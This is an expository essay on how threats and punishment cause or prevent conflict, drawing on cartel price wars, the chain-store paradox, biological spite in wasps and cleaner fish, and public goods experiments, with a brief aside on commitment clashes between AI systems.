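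The outcomes that incentives permit also depend on the firms' information. In the two-firm example, a failure of demand leaves both firms without sales, while undercutting leaves only the undercut firm without them. An auditor with access to both firms' books could tell which had happened, and the firms could stop fighting over false alarms. In other settings, the evidence points towards one firm without proving its guilt. According to Ellison's slides, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) show that firms can then often avoid the waste of a price war by moving market share from the suspect to the others. Like penance in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this punishment is profitable for those who impose it. Green and Porter rule it out by assuming that firms cannot single out a suspect.

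### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel, then legal in the United States, of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Ellison (2022) describes in a lecture how its manager, Albert Fink, announced the official price each week and had people count the wagons leaving Chicago. The members could therefore see how much each carried, but not whether one had secretly offered a customer a lower price. In Green and Porter's model the price is visible and output is hidden, but the problem is the same.

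Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways switched between cooperation and competition. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in prices and quantities. According to Ellison's lecture, the price averaged about 28 cents per 100 pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents during price wars. The wars took up about 28 per cent of the weeks. When the first one began, the price fell from about 35 cents to 16.

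The share of weeks spent at war depends on how one identifies a war. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, report that Porter's estimates classify 246 of the 328 weeks as stable, which leaves a quarter at war. The reports from the time that Porter also used classify only 203 weeks as stable, which leaves 38 per cent at war. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information*, developed a method that allows for such classification errors, and also found that the railways had at times stopped cooperating.

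These switches could have been Green and Porter's wars, or ordinary failures of a cartel that its members later repaired. To tell which, one has to know what set the wars off. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for signs that might have made the railways suspect cheating, and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. He says in his lecture that a war seemed more likely after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total demand had been unusually high, but the evidence was only marginally significant and there were just 8 to 11 wars to study.

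The estimated triggers were also too weak to deter cheating. Ellison explains that a railway could gain about 10 per cent in market share by cheating, while raising the chance of a war by only a few per cent. Either Fink was too slow to start wars or he responded to something the data do not capture. Ellison also found suggestive evidence of secret price cuts, so some members may have cheated.

Mariuzzo and Walsh found that price wars tended to follow an event outside the cartel, an unexpected rise in the price of grain in New York. A rise one standard deviation above expectations raised the chance of instability by about 3 percentage points at first and 15 in the long run. Unusual market shares did not seem to matter. Mariuzzo and Walsh suggest that each railway saw a boom it had not profited from and could not be sure what the others had been charging. These wars look more like responses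 to a mistaken suspicion of cheating, although the finding doesn't show that nobody had cheated.

*The JEC Revisited* (2009) instead treats the price wars as breakdowns of the cartel and links them to the railways' heavy debts. It compares the railways with a cartel of express companies from the same period, whose members were all creditors and which had no breakdowns. Overall, there is strong evidence that the railways alternated between high and low prices, but much weaker evidence that they did so to deter cheating.

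### The customers

The firms' customers, whom we have not yet considered, have the opposite interest in prices. At the cartel's average volume of about 25,000 tons a week, the difference between transport rates of 28 and 16 cents was worth roughly $61,000 a week to them. They gained from every price war, though the wars protected the cooperation that kept rates high.

Customers also lose more from cooperation than the firms gain. One reason, given in the US Sentencing Guidelines in a passage quoted by the American Antitrust Institute (2014), is that some consumers do not buy at the higher price. If demand in the two-firm example falls in a straight line as the price rises, and the cost per unit is constant, then in a period when customers buy, the monopoly price earns the firms 20 and costs the customers 30, with the other 10 going to nobody.

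If the customers count as parties, not every party prefers to skip the war anymore. While the firms sell at cost, no other price would make everyone better off, even with side payments, so the war is not conflict by the welfare-loss definition. The firms' cooperation may be conflict by that definition, because if the customers could pay the firms 25 per period to sell at cost, both sides would be 5 better off than under the monopoly price. Thousands of separate customers could hardly arrange such a payment, so whether the cooperation is conflict again depends on which alternatives count as available.

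The example leaves out a drawback of low railway prices. Ellison points out that carrying grain was cheap once the track existed, but building the track was enormously expensive, and many railways went bankrupt. Customers who enjoyed a price war might have had fewer lines to choose from later. This is a reason to let railways recover their costs, but it doesn't justify whatever price a cartel can sustain.

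Green and Porter concluded that if price wars hold a cartel together, repeated wars are no reason for governments to leave the industry alone. Some people had argued that they were, because competition was already defeating the cartels. The customers in the example would do best if the firms were known to forgive every low price, because then neither firm could trust the other to keep its price up, and both would always sell at cost.

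## Deterrent threats and the chain store that fights to build a reputation

A cartel's price wars hurt its own members. A firm can also start a price war against an outsider to keep other outsiders away. The economist Reinhard Selten examined this strategy in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978).

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the store can either share the market or fight with low prices. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, gives the payoffs for a single town:

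| | Store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

Fighting looks sensible. Suppose the first seven competitors enter and the store fights them all, earning nothing. Trockel calculates that if this keeps out just the next nine, the store earns 45 from those nine towns, more than the 40 it would get by sharing all 20.

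Backward induction, the reasoning that ruled out cooperation between players who know which round is last, leads to the opposite conclusion. In the last town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares and the competitor enters. A fight in the 19th town cannot change that, so the store shares there too, and so on back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that this holds even if the store has fought every competitor so far, and the next one will still expect it to share. Selten did not expect even well-informed people to play this way, and he looked to the limits of human reasoning to explain why.

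### A small chance that the store likes to fight

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain the fighting without assuming that anyone reasons badly. In their model, competitors are slightly unsure what the store wants. With a small probability p, the store is "strong", meaning it would rather fight than share even in a single town, perhaps because its costs are low or it enjoys being tough. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs in the table. A strong store always fights, so a store that shares even once reveals it is weak, and all later competitors enter.

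Let b be what a competitor gains by entering unopposed, divided by the difference between its best and worst results from entering. Here the gain is 1 and the difference is 2, so b is 0.5. Entering is profitable on average if the probability of a fight is below b.

In the last town only a strong store fights, so the competitor enters if p is below b. With two towns left, a weak store has a reason to fight only if this might keep the last competitor out. For that, a fight must raise the last competitor's estimate of p to at least b. If q is the total probability of a fight, Bayes' rule puts the new estimate at p/q, because a strong store is certain to fight. A weak store can therefore fight just often enough to make q equal to p/b. The competitor enters if p/b is below b, which means that p is below b². Each additional town adds another factor of b, so with n towns left the competitor stays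 out if

p > bⁿ.

Suppose p is 1 per cent. This is between 0.5⁷ (about 0.8 per cent) and 0.5⁶ (about 1.6 per cent), so competitors stay out until six towns remain.

| Towns left | Probability that the store would fight | What the competitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% | Stays out |
| 7 | 64% | Stays out |
| 6 | 32% | Enters |

In the 20-town game, 14 competitors stay out without a fight. The store expects to earn 82 in total, compared with 40 if everyone knew it was weak. Even if p were only one in a thousand, competitors would stay out until nine towns remained. But with these payoffs, a weak store gives in to the first competitor if it values profit in the next town at less than 40 per cent of profit in this one.

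Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result by making competitors uncertain about something different. In their model, the store always loses by fighting in any one town, but competitors think it might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. As this doubt shrinks towards zero, fighting still has a real chance of deterring the next competitor, while the probability that any fight occurs falls to zero.

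The reputation works because competitors can't tell a weak store, which is calculating, from a strong one, which likes to fight. With eight or more towns left, both kinds are certain to fight, so a competitor who sees several early fights learns nothing and still puts the chance that the store is strong at 1 per cent. The two kinds begin to behave differently only when few towns remain. A weak store therefore has good reason to hide its motives, which makes this an example of the private information that Clifton lists among the causes of conflict.

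Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that the store's reputation can survive even if every competitor knows that the store is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

Kreps and Wilson also admit that they suspect a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of such a game by choosing the small doubt cleverly, and game theory has no rule for choosing it. Trockel tries to do without doubts about payoffs. He has the store settle its response before it knows whether the competitor will enter, and shows that deterrence can then be an equilibrium even if everyone knows that the store only wants profit. However, a plan to fight in the last town makes sense only if the store is certain that no competitor will enter there.

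### Do people fight for a reputation?

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the game with eight competitors in a row. Weak monopolists often fought the early ones, even when the experimenters had included no strong monopolists. Competitors may still have doubted that every monopolist was weak, since some people like to fight. Other results contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions. Among inexperienced weak monopolists who had not yet backed down, half still fought in the next-to-last round, when there was little left to gain.

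That last figure comes from Tingley and Walter's *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (2011). They ran the same game with students at Princeton. A weak defender received 300 points if the challenger stayed out, 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. One in three defenders did better by fighting than by backing down, and challengers knew this proportion but not which type they faced.

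When the game had only one round, weak defenders chose to fight 8 per cent of the time. When they faced eight challengers in turn and had some practice, about half of them fought the first one. This is good evidence that most of the fighting was for reputation. One player advised fighting in the first three rounds of a four-round game and giving in during the last, when "no one's going to see the results of your action."

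The theory predicted the details less well. It predicted that every weak defender in the game with eight challengers would fight the first three. In the game with four, it predicted that about 36 per cent of the first challengers would enter, but more than 80 per cent did. Some defenders kept fighting after it no longer benefited them. Tingley and Walter suggest that these defenders got too little feedback to notice the mistake, never fully understood the game, or enjoyed being known as strong.

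Experiments that look more like real markets have given mixed results. According to Bruttel and Glöckner (2017), one early study found no predatory pricing even under conditions that strongly favoured it. Harrison (1988) did find it, but Goeree and Gomez (1998) could replicate the result only with a simpler design.

*Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) studies a real case, the American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated its trade around 1900. It compares the company's prices with its costs and concludes that the price wars after two major waves of entry were predatory. The wars strengthened the company's reputation as a willing predator. This most clearly helped it buy up rivals for less, and it may also have discouraged others from building refineries. The company fought price wars only when they were relatively cheap.

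### What the fighting protects

A weak store gains nothing from a competitor's loss itself, and would be just as happy if the competitor left and got rich elsewhere. The harm is only a means to an end, like the costly punishment that kept two players cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But both of those players would want the threat of punishment to exist, because it gives them each 3 per round when they might otherwise have had 1. The chain store's threat raises its own payoff from 2 to 5 and lowers the competitor's from 2 to 1, so the competitors would abolish it if they could.

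In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong use "teaching" to mean accepting a poor result now in order to change what others do later. Teaching can benefit both sides, as when a borrower repays loans to build trust, or it can benefit the teacher but harm society, as when a monopolist fights new competitors.

Publicizing past punishments as a threat can also support cooperation. In *Making an Example*, Cimpeanu and Han (2020) simulated a population playing one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Some players give up 1 to take 3 from anyone who defects against them, then give up another 1 to make the punishment known. Some defectors take notice and cooperate with these punishers from then on, so each such meeting gives both players 1. If the defector had ignored the warning, they would have ended with −1 and the punisher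 with −3. When punishers could advertise, the population cooperated more, was much better off, and had less need to punish. The chain store similarly builds its reputation by hurting one party where others can see it.

Neither definition of conflict separates the chain store's threat from costly punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As with that punishment, each fight that a weak store starts is costly harm, but the threat isn't conflict by the welfare-loss definition while it works. The monopoly pays the store 5 and the competitor 1, while a shared market would pay them 2 each, so sharing would not make both firms better off. The competitor also could not compensate the store for letting it in, because it would gain only 1 and the store would lose 3. If customers count as parties, the monopoly may be inefficient for the same reason as the cartel's high prices, but the same would be true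 of a monopoly that nobody had fought to protect.

### Deterrence, compellence and extortion

The store's threat is a deterrent in the sense the economist Thomas Schelling used in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A deterrent threat is meant to keep someone from acting, so whoever makes it can simply wait. Schelling contrasted deterrence with compellence, which is meant to make someone act. A compellent threat usually needs a deadline, and the threatener often does harm until the other side complies. The threat also needs a believable promise to stop. The sugar company seems to have used its price wars for both, to keep new refineries from opening and to make existing rivals sell out cheaply.

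Extortion means using a threat to get something one has no right to, and the threat can either deter or compel. A gang deters when it warns a witness not to testify, and compels when it demands money. A creditor who threatens to sue also compels, but this is not extortion because the creditor is only asking for what the debtor owes.

Payoffs alone therefore can't show whether a threat is extortion. Suppose the chain store holds a valid exclusive licence to trade in one town. The payoffs and the threat are unchanged, but the store is now defending a right. Without the licence, it is forcing a competitor out of a lawful business. Similarly, suppose A threatens to spend 1 dollar to destroy 3 of B's dollars unless B hands over 1 dollar. This is extortion if B owes A nothing, but if B took the dollar from A yesterday, A is trying to get it back, though by rough means.

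Comparing the target's position with what it would have been if nobody could make threats avoids arguments about rights, but it misclassifies some threats. This baseline works for the chain store, whose competitors would be better off without the threat, and for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players would be worse off without it. But it wrongly counts a shopkeeper's threat to prosecute thieves as extortion, because the thieves would also be better off without the threat.

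The usual course of events is no better as a baseline. If a gang has collected protection money from a shop for ten years, payment is what usually happens, so by that standard the gang's threats only preserve the existing arrangement. The line between deterrence and extortion has to depend on what each party is entitled to, and the parties may disagree about that. Two countries that claim the same island can each regard their own threats as deterrence and the other's as extortion. If both also have a policy of never giving in to extortion, both may have to carry out their threats.

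### When threats fail

A threat that works harms nobody, whether or not it is extortion. Under either definition, conflict occurs when a threat fails and someone carries it out.

This can happen because the target takes a reasonable gamble and loses. With six towns left, the competitor enters because there is a 68 per cent chance that the store will share. If the store fights, both get 0 in that town. For a weak store, this is costly harm, and it is also conflict by the welfare-loss definition because both would have preferred the competitor to stay out. Under that definition, giving in to the threat is an acceptable way to avoid the conflict.

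In Milgrom and Roberts's model, some markets are so profitable that a competitor enters even though it is certain to face a fight. The store fights because other potential competitors are watching. Staying out would not have been better for both here, since the competitor profits from entering despite the fight. Sharing the market would have been better for both if it had not damaged the store's reputation. So if we count only alternatives the parties would really have followed, the fight is costly harm but not conflict by the welfare-loss definition.

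Fights last longer when both sides have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single competitor that can enter repeatedly and may itself be strong, meaning it gains from entering even when the store fights. Suppose each side has a 1 per cent chance of being strong. With the payoffs used here, their formulas imply that the competitor gives up at once about 78 per cent of the time. Otherwise a war begins in which each side loses money while waiting for the other to quit. About half of these wars end within the first third of the time available, but two weak firms could keep bluffing until 99 per cent of the time had passed.

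Milgrom and Roberts think this closely resembles what happened when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, where it competed with Maxwell House. Fierce price wars followed, and they may have been a central reason Procter & Gamble decided not to enter New York City.

Threats can also fail because the parties have made incompatible commitments. Suppose two parties must divide 10. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, either to stay flexible or to commit to accepting no less than 8. If both stay flexible, they get 5 each. If only one commits, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both commit, neither can back down and both get nothing.

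Let x be the probability that the other party commits. Committing is then worth 8(1 − x), and staying flexible is worth 5(1 − x) + 2x, so committing is better if x is below 0.6. If each party thinks there is an even chance that the other will commit, both commit and both get 0, though each chose sensibly given its beliefs. The result is conflict under both definitions, because the parties could have had 5 each, and each party's refusal to accept 2 also deprives the other of 8.

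Clifton argues that advanced AI systems would still face this problem even if they had better ways to make credible commitments or disclose private information, because they would sometimes have to commit before knowing what others had committed to. More credible commitments might even make things worse by encouraging agents to make more threats.

One remedy Clifton discusses is a fallback, in which each party commits in advance to a further round of bargaining if their first commitments clash. Suppose the fallback in the example gives each party 4. Each party then does better by committing to 8, whatever the other does, so both commit and both get 4. That is less than the 5 they could have had, but more than the 3.2 each can expect in the symmetric equilibrium without a fallback, where each party commits with probability 0.6.

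Another proposal is to give an AI system a surrogate goal. The system would respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseer cares about. Proponents hope that others would then threaten to do the harmless thing instead. If commitments clashed and someone carried out that threat, the overseer would lose little.

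## How biologists separate spite from punishment

Animals and even bacteria harm others in ways that also harm themselves. Biologists can't ask them why, so they classify these acts by their effects. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sets out the scheme that the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton developed from 1964 onwards. It classifies an act by whether it leaves the actor with more or fewer offspring, and whether it leaves the recipient with more or fewer.

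| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Spite in this sense requires no ill will, though so far the word has meant a preference for frustrating others. Both parties lose in the bottom right cell, which resembles the costly-harm definition of conflict, but biologists count the losses differently.

### How spite could evolve

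Natural selection should remove a behaviour that leaves an animal with fewer offspring. Hamilton's explanation for the exceptions is that a gene can also spread through copies of itself in other individuals. A behaviour evolves if

−C + RB > 0,

where C is the number of offspring the actor loses, B is the number the recipient gains, and R is the relatedness between them. Harm makes B negative. If the actor also pays a cost, the condition can hold only if R is negative too.

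Relatedness is negative when the victim is genetically less similar to the actor than those who benefit from the victim's loss. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, write it as

R = (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂),

where Q₁ is the probability that the actor and the victim share a gene, and Q₂ is the same probability for the actor and a bystander who benefits.

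Suppose animals compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation. One gives up 1 offspring to deprive a rival of 3, which opens 4 places for the offspring of bystanders. If Q₁ is 1/4 and Q₂ is 1/2, then R is −1/2, and the condition gives −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so the behaviour spreads. If the actor picks its victims at random, Q₁ equals Q₂ and R is zero, so only the actor's loss of 1 remains and the behaviour dies out.

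Spite of this kind therefore needs a third party. When A paid 1 dollar to destroy 3 of B's dollars, nobody received the money, but here other animals gain every place the two animals lose. If these bystanders count as parties, the harm isn't conflict by the welfare-loss definition, because no alternative would give everyone more offspring. If only the actor and the victim count, and each cares only about its own offspring, the harm is conflict.

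### Counting over a lifetime

West and colleagues argue that biologists should count costs and benefits over an animal's whole life. An animal that loses something by punishing another, but later gains more from the victim's better behaviour, bears no net cost, so its act can't be spite.

The broken agreement in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this matters. If payoffs are counted as offspring, A gives up one to make B lose three. Both then cooperate, whereas we assume they would otherwise have defected in every remaining round.

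| Counted up to | Effect on A | Effect on B | Hamilton's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The punishment itself | −1 | −3 | Spite |
| One round later | +1 | −1 | Selfishness |
| Two rounds later | +3 | +1 | Mutual benefit |
| Nine rounds later | +17 | +15 | Mutual benefit |

Punished animals often never recover their losses, so the punishment remains selfish in the biological sense, meaning that the punisher gains and the victim loses. Dominant animals commonly attack subordinates that act against their interests, and the subordinates often stop. Animals use punishment to maintain rank, discourage parasites and cheats, discipline offspring and mates, and keep others cooperating. Biologists call this negative reciprocity, the counterpart of returning a favour. Much of it resembles the chain store's price wars, since it changes the victim's behaviour in a way that benefits only the punisher.

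Punishment can be selfish, altruistic or spiteful, depending on who gains and how. West and colleagues object to the phrase "altruistic punishment" because calling an act punishment doesn't specify who gains from it. If punishing makes the punisher's group more cooperative, the punisher may benefit, and the act is selfish. The punisher may instead lose while its relatives gain, either because the victim now helps them (altruistic punishment) or because the victim no longer competes with them (spiteful punishment).

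To count harm as punishment, biologists also require that the punisher gain in absolute terms. Losing 1 to make the victim lose 3 leaves the punisher 2 better off relative to the victim, but this doesn't by itself give it more offspring, though it may if higher rank brings food or mates. Raihani and Bshary (2019) argue in *Punishment* that people often punish to equalise or raise their payoffs relative to the target's, so what looks like spite may be a way of competing.

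### Whose benefit is it?

Even when biologists count effects over a lifetime, they can disagree about whether a benefit belongs to the actor or its relatives. Suppose the 4 places in the example are shared equally among all N animals in a well-mixed population, including the actor, so that the actor gets back 4/N. In a population of three, it gets back 1.33, more than the 1 it gave up, so the harm is selfish. In a population of five, it gets back 0.8, so the harm leaves it worse off.

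Hamilton and several later theorists called such harm spite when it evolved in small populations. Patel and colleagues say this is because the theorists counted the actor among the bystanders, and so recorded part of its own gain as a benefit passed on through relatedness. They also reanalysed a well-known model in which animals hold "super-territories", larger than they need, apparently to keep others out. They found the same best territory size as the original model, but showed that it evolves because the holder's own offspring face less competition.

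One rival proposal classifies an act by its primary effects and ignores any resulting benefit to the actor. A super-territory would then be spiteful, because holding it costs the owner some fertility and deprives its neighbours. Patel and colleagues reply that this puts harm that benefits the actor in the same category as harm that benefits only its relatives, although the two evolve under different conditions. Their argument is good for explaining evolution but less decisive for measuring how much damage the animals do, since the neighbours lose the same amount under either label.

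Biologists also disagree about how spite can evolve. Patel and colleagues conclude that true spite requires an animal to direct harm at less similar individuals. But *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite under isolation* presents a model in which individuals spoil the environment for later generations, at a cost to themselves and without regard to who will live there. In the model, this behavior can evolve even in local groups of 50. Relatives tend to live near each other, so where and when the damage occurs may be enough to spare them.

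### Soldier wasps

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* is one of the best-known candidates for true spite. A female usually lays one male and one female egg in a moth egg. Each wasp egg divides into many genetically identical embryos inside the growing caterpillar. Most become ordinary larvae, but some become soldiers, which never reproduce. Female soldiers kill many of their brothers, which leaves more food for their identical sisters.

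Hamilton measured cost in lost offspring, so biting costs a sterile soldier nothing. The cost comes earlier, when an embryo develops into a soldier. The soldier's whole way of life might therefore be spiteful, much as grim trigger's harm lies in the whole strategy rather than in any one move.

If soldiers harm others for the sake of closer kin, they should attack distant relatives more readily than close ones. Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, tested this by mating females with males from either their own strain or another. This produced some pairs of broods that were more closely related than others. In each of 244 trials, they put one soldier in a dish with a mass of embryos of the opposite sex and watched for an hour to see whether it bit them.

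Female soldiers attacked more often than males, as expected. But soldiers of both sexes attacked closer relatives more, which contradicts both the prediction and earlier observations. Dunn and colleagues suggest this may be because they had to use a larger, later-emerging type of soldier that mainly fights other species. They also speculate that low relatedness signals that mates will be scarce, which would make brothers worth keeping. The result weakens the case for finely tuned spite, though it doesn't show that killing brothers fails to help sisters.

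When female soldier larvae kill their brothers, the killing may benefit the brothers too. Otsuki, Uka and colleagues (2019), in *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male*, modelled a caterpillar that can feed 2,000 wasps, which mate as soon as they emerge. If every male survives to mate and can fertilise 20 females, 96 males are enough. Any further male takes the place of a female with whom his identical brothers could have mated. With more realistic male deaths and a range of mating abilities, the model roughly matches the 40 to 120 males per 2,000 wasps that Otsuki and colleagues estimated from broods in Japan. They estimated that the best rate of killing is about 94 to 98 per cent of the males.

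A killed male leaves no offspring, so he loses by Hamilton's table, but his genes do better through his brothers, and by that measure he gains. Otsuki and colleagues even call the killing self-sacrifice, although male larvae often hide from the soldiers in the caterpillar's fat. The researchers think hiding ensures that a few males survive. Their conclusion also depends on males rarely finding mates after leaving the caterpillar. If many did, males and females would have conflicting interests in how many males survive.

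Some bacteria blur the distinction further, because their spite can also be a punishment. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases an iron-gathering substance that its neighbours can use without making any themselves. It also produces toxins that kill susceptible strains. *Spite versus cheats* reports experiments in which the strains that contributed none of the iron-gathering substance were always susceptible, so the toxins punished cheats. According to the accompanying model, such punishers can do well in structured populations once they are fairly common, but can't spread when rare.

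### Cleaner fish

Cleaner fish are a clearer example of punishment that benefits the punisher. They eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer the client's protective mucus. A male often works in a pair with the largest female in his harem. If she bites off some mucus, the client leaves, so she gets a meal and he loses his. *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior* reports that males chase females that cheat, and that clients usually get better service from a pair than from a lone female, mainly because females cheat less when a male is present.

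In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, experimenters reproduced this with a plastic plate holding 12 flakes of ordinary food and 2 pieces of prawn, which the fish prefer. The female could keep eating as long as she took flakes. When she took a prawn, the experimenters removed the plate, let the male in and watched for about 30 seconds to see whether he punished her. They also varied whether the partition between the two fish was transparent or opaque. If females take prawn less often when the male can see them, they are responding to the prospect of punishment. The fish were sensitive to what their partners could see.

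*Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* treats punishment as an investment. If it were only an investment, a male should punish a familiar female more, because he can expect more future meals with her. But if a pair depend on each other to breed, hurting her also hurts him, so he should be harsher with strangers. The study found that females cooperated more with males they didn't know.

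If a chase takes a little of the male's energy but brings him more food later, it is selfish by the lifetime rule. But these experiments recorded food choices and chases, not how many young a male fathers over his life. West and colleagues acknowledge that such future effects are hard to measure, and that it can be better to describe an act by its immediate effects when the later ones are unknown. Confirmed cases of spite are scarce partly because a later benefit to the actor is hard to rule out.

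### Function and motive

A male cleaner fish can punish a cheat without having future meals in mind. West and colleagues illustrate the point with gulls, which remove broken eggshells from their nests. The gull responds to objects that are white, light and frilly at the edge, but the function of the behaviour is to hide the chicks from predators. Similarly, anger at a cheat could drive punishment whose function is to make the cheat cooperate.

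The psychologist Keith Jensen distinguishes functional spite from psychological spite. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* draws on his distinction and separates both from the evolutionary spite in Hamilton's table. An act is functionally spiteful if it harms both parties in the short term, whether or not the actor benefits later. Psychological spite depends on what the actor wants. A male cleaner fish's chase of a female can therefore be functionally spiteful and also selfish over his lifetime, whether or not he wants her to suffer.

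In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello tested chimpanzees' motives by varying the provocation. Captive chimpanzees did not knock food away from another chimpanzee merely because they had ended up with less, but they did retaliate against one that had stolen from them. They apparently cared about the theft and not just the unequal result. Vengefulness would still count as spite in the Center on Long-Term Risk's sense, but a chimpanzee that only wanted to discourage theft might also have retaliated.

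### Does the lifetime rule work for conflict?

The costly-harm definition given earlier has to be measured in immediate payoffs. If it used lifetime payoffs instead, including the effects of how others respond, the cleaner's chase and a chain store's successful price war would no longer count as conflict, because the one who does the harm comes out ahead. Harm would count only if it left both parties worse off than restraint would have. If the two parties cared only about their own payoffs, both would then prefer restraint, so all such harm would also be conflict by the welfare-loss definition, provided restraint was available.

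This would remove much of the disagreement between the definitions, but the result depends on what would have happened without the harm. In the ten-round example, the punishment is spite even when its effects are counted over the whole game, if B would have gone back to cooperating anyway.

Biologists judge a behaviour by its average result across many animals, because natural selection depends on that average, so one chase that fails to reform a female doesn't make chasing spiteful. Clifton's definition of conflict is about what happened in a particular case, and a failed punishment leaves both sides worse off even if punishing usually works. Biologists can also count gains and losses over an animal's lifetime, but a firm or a state may last indefinitely, so someone has to decide when to stop counting.

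*The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) reviews evidence that hidden threats limit selfishness in some animal groups but seem ineffective in others. Where these threats work, there may be no attacks to record, as with grim trigger.

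## People who pay to punish in public goods experiments

Experimenters can test a threat's effect by having people play the same game with and without it. Economists often use the public goods game, a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma for more than two players. In the version described in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), four people each receive 20 tokens per round and decide at the same time how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including those who gave nothing.

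Each token contributed to the project therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so anyone who cares only about money keeps all 20.

| | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute everything, one nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

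In the punishment stage, each player sees what each of the others gave and can assign them points. Each point removes a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. One point costs the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, and the price then rises faster, up to 30 tokens for ten points. If three contributors each assign one point to a free rider who has earned 44 tokens, they pay 3 tokens in total and the free rider loses 13.2. The free rider keeps 30.8, slightly less than the 32 he or she would have earned by contributing.

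Fehr and Gächter told their players that the game would last exactly ten rounds. By backward induction, selfish players would then never pay to punish, so the standard theory predicted no contributions with or without punishment.

### Punishing strangers

The players were 112 students in Zurich. Some, called "partners", stayed in the same group of four throughout. The others, called "strangers", joined a new group each round, drawn at random from the 24 people in the session. They had less than a 0.05 per cent chance of meeting the same three people again in the next round. Even partners could not build individual reputations, because the computer shuffled the order in which it listed the others' contributions. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

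The table gives average contributions out of 20.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of partners contributed everything they had, while 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, so the threat worked before anyone had carried it out. They fell as soon as punishment was no longer possible.

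Players mainly punished those who gave less than the rest of their group, and the further someone fell short, the more they lost. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two thirds of that round's earnings. When strangers were punished for giving less than their full 20 tokens, they gave more in the next round in 78 per cent of cases, by an average of 3.8 tokens. Some of them might have given more anyway after an unusually low contribution, but without punishment contributions generally fell.

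The person who punished a stranger got almost none of the benefit, because the punisher had usually moved to another group by the next round. If the offender gave 3.8 more tokens in that round, each of the other three members of the offender's new group gained about 1.5 tokens and the offender lost about 2.3. Economists call such punishment altruistic, though the punisher may not have wanted to help anyone.

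The strangers still had a 0.05 per cent chance of meeting the same group again, so Fehr and Gächter (1999), in a longer version of the paper with the same title, also describe a treatment in which no two people met more than once. Contributions and punishment did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary strangers. They also found that free riding provoked strong negative emotions among cooperators, and they suggest that these emotions make threats credible. Grim trigger is credible because carrying it out serves the player's interest, whereas people in these experiments could expect punishment because others would be angry enough to pay for it.

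### Did the punishment pay for itself?

Higher contributions do not always mean higher earnings, because each punishment costs both the person who imposes it and the person who receives it. Punishment at first lowered earnings in Fehr and Gächter's groups. Partners earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onward, but strangers did so only in the last two rounds. In the last round, earnings with punishment were about 20 per cent higher for partners and 10 per cent higher for strangers.

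If nobody had spent or lost anything through punishment, the contributions in the last round would have raised partners' earnings by about 41 per cent and strangers' by about 30 per cent. Punishment still used up roughly half of that gain for partners and two thirds for strangers.

The benefits were also uneven. Fehr and Gächter looked separately at free riders, people who had contributed nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. Over the whole game, free riders earned 16 per cent less with punishment than without it among partners, and 24 per cent less among strangers. They made up a fifth of the partners and more than half of the strangers.

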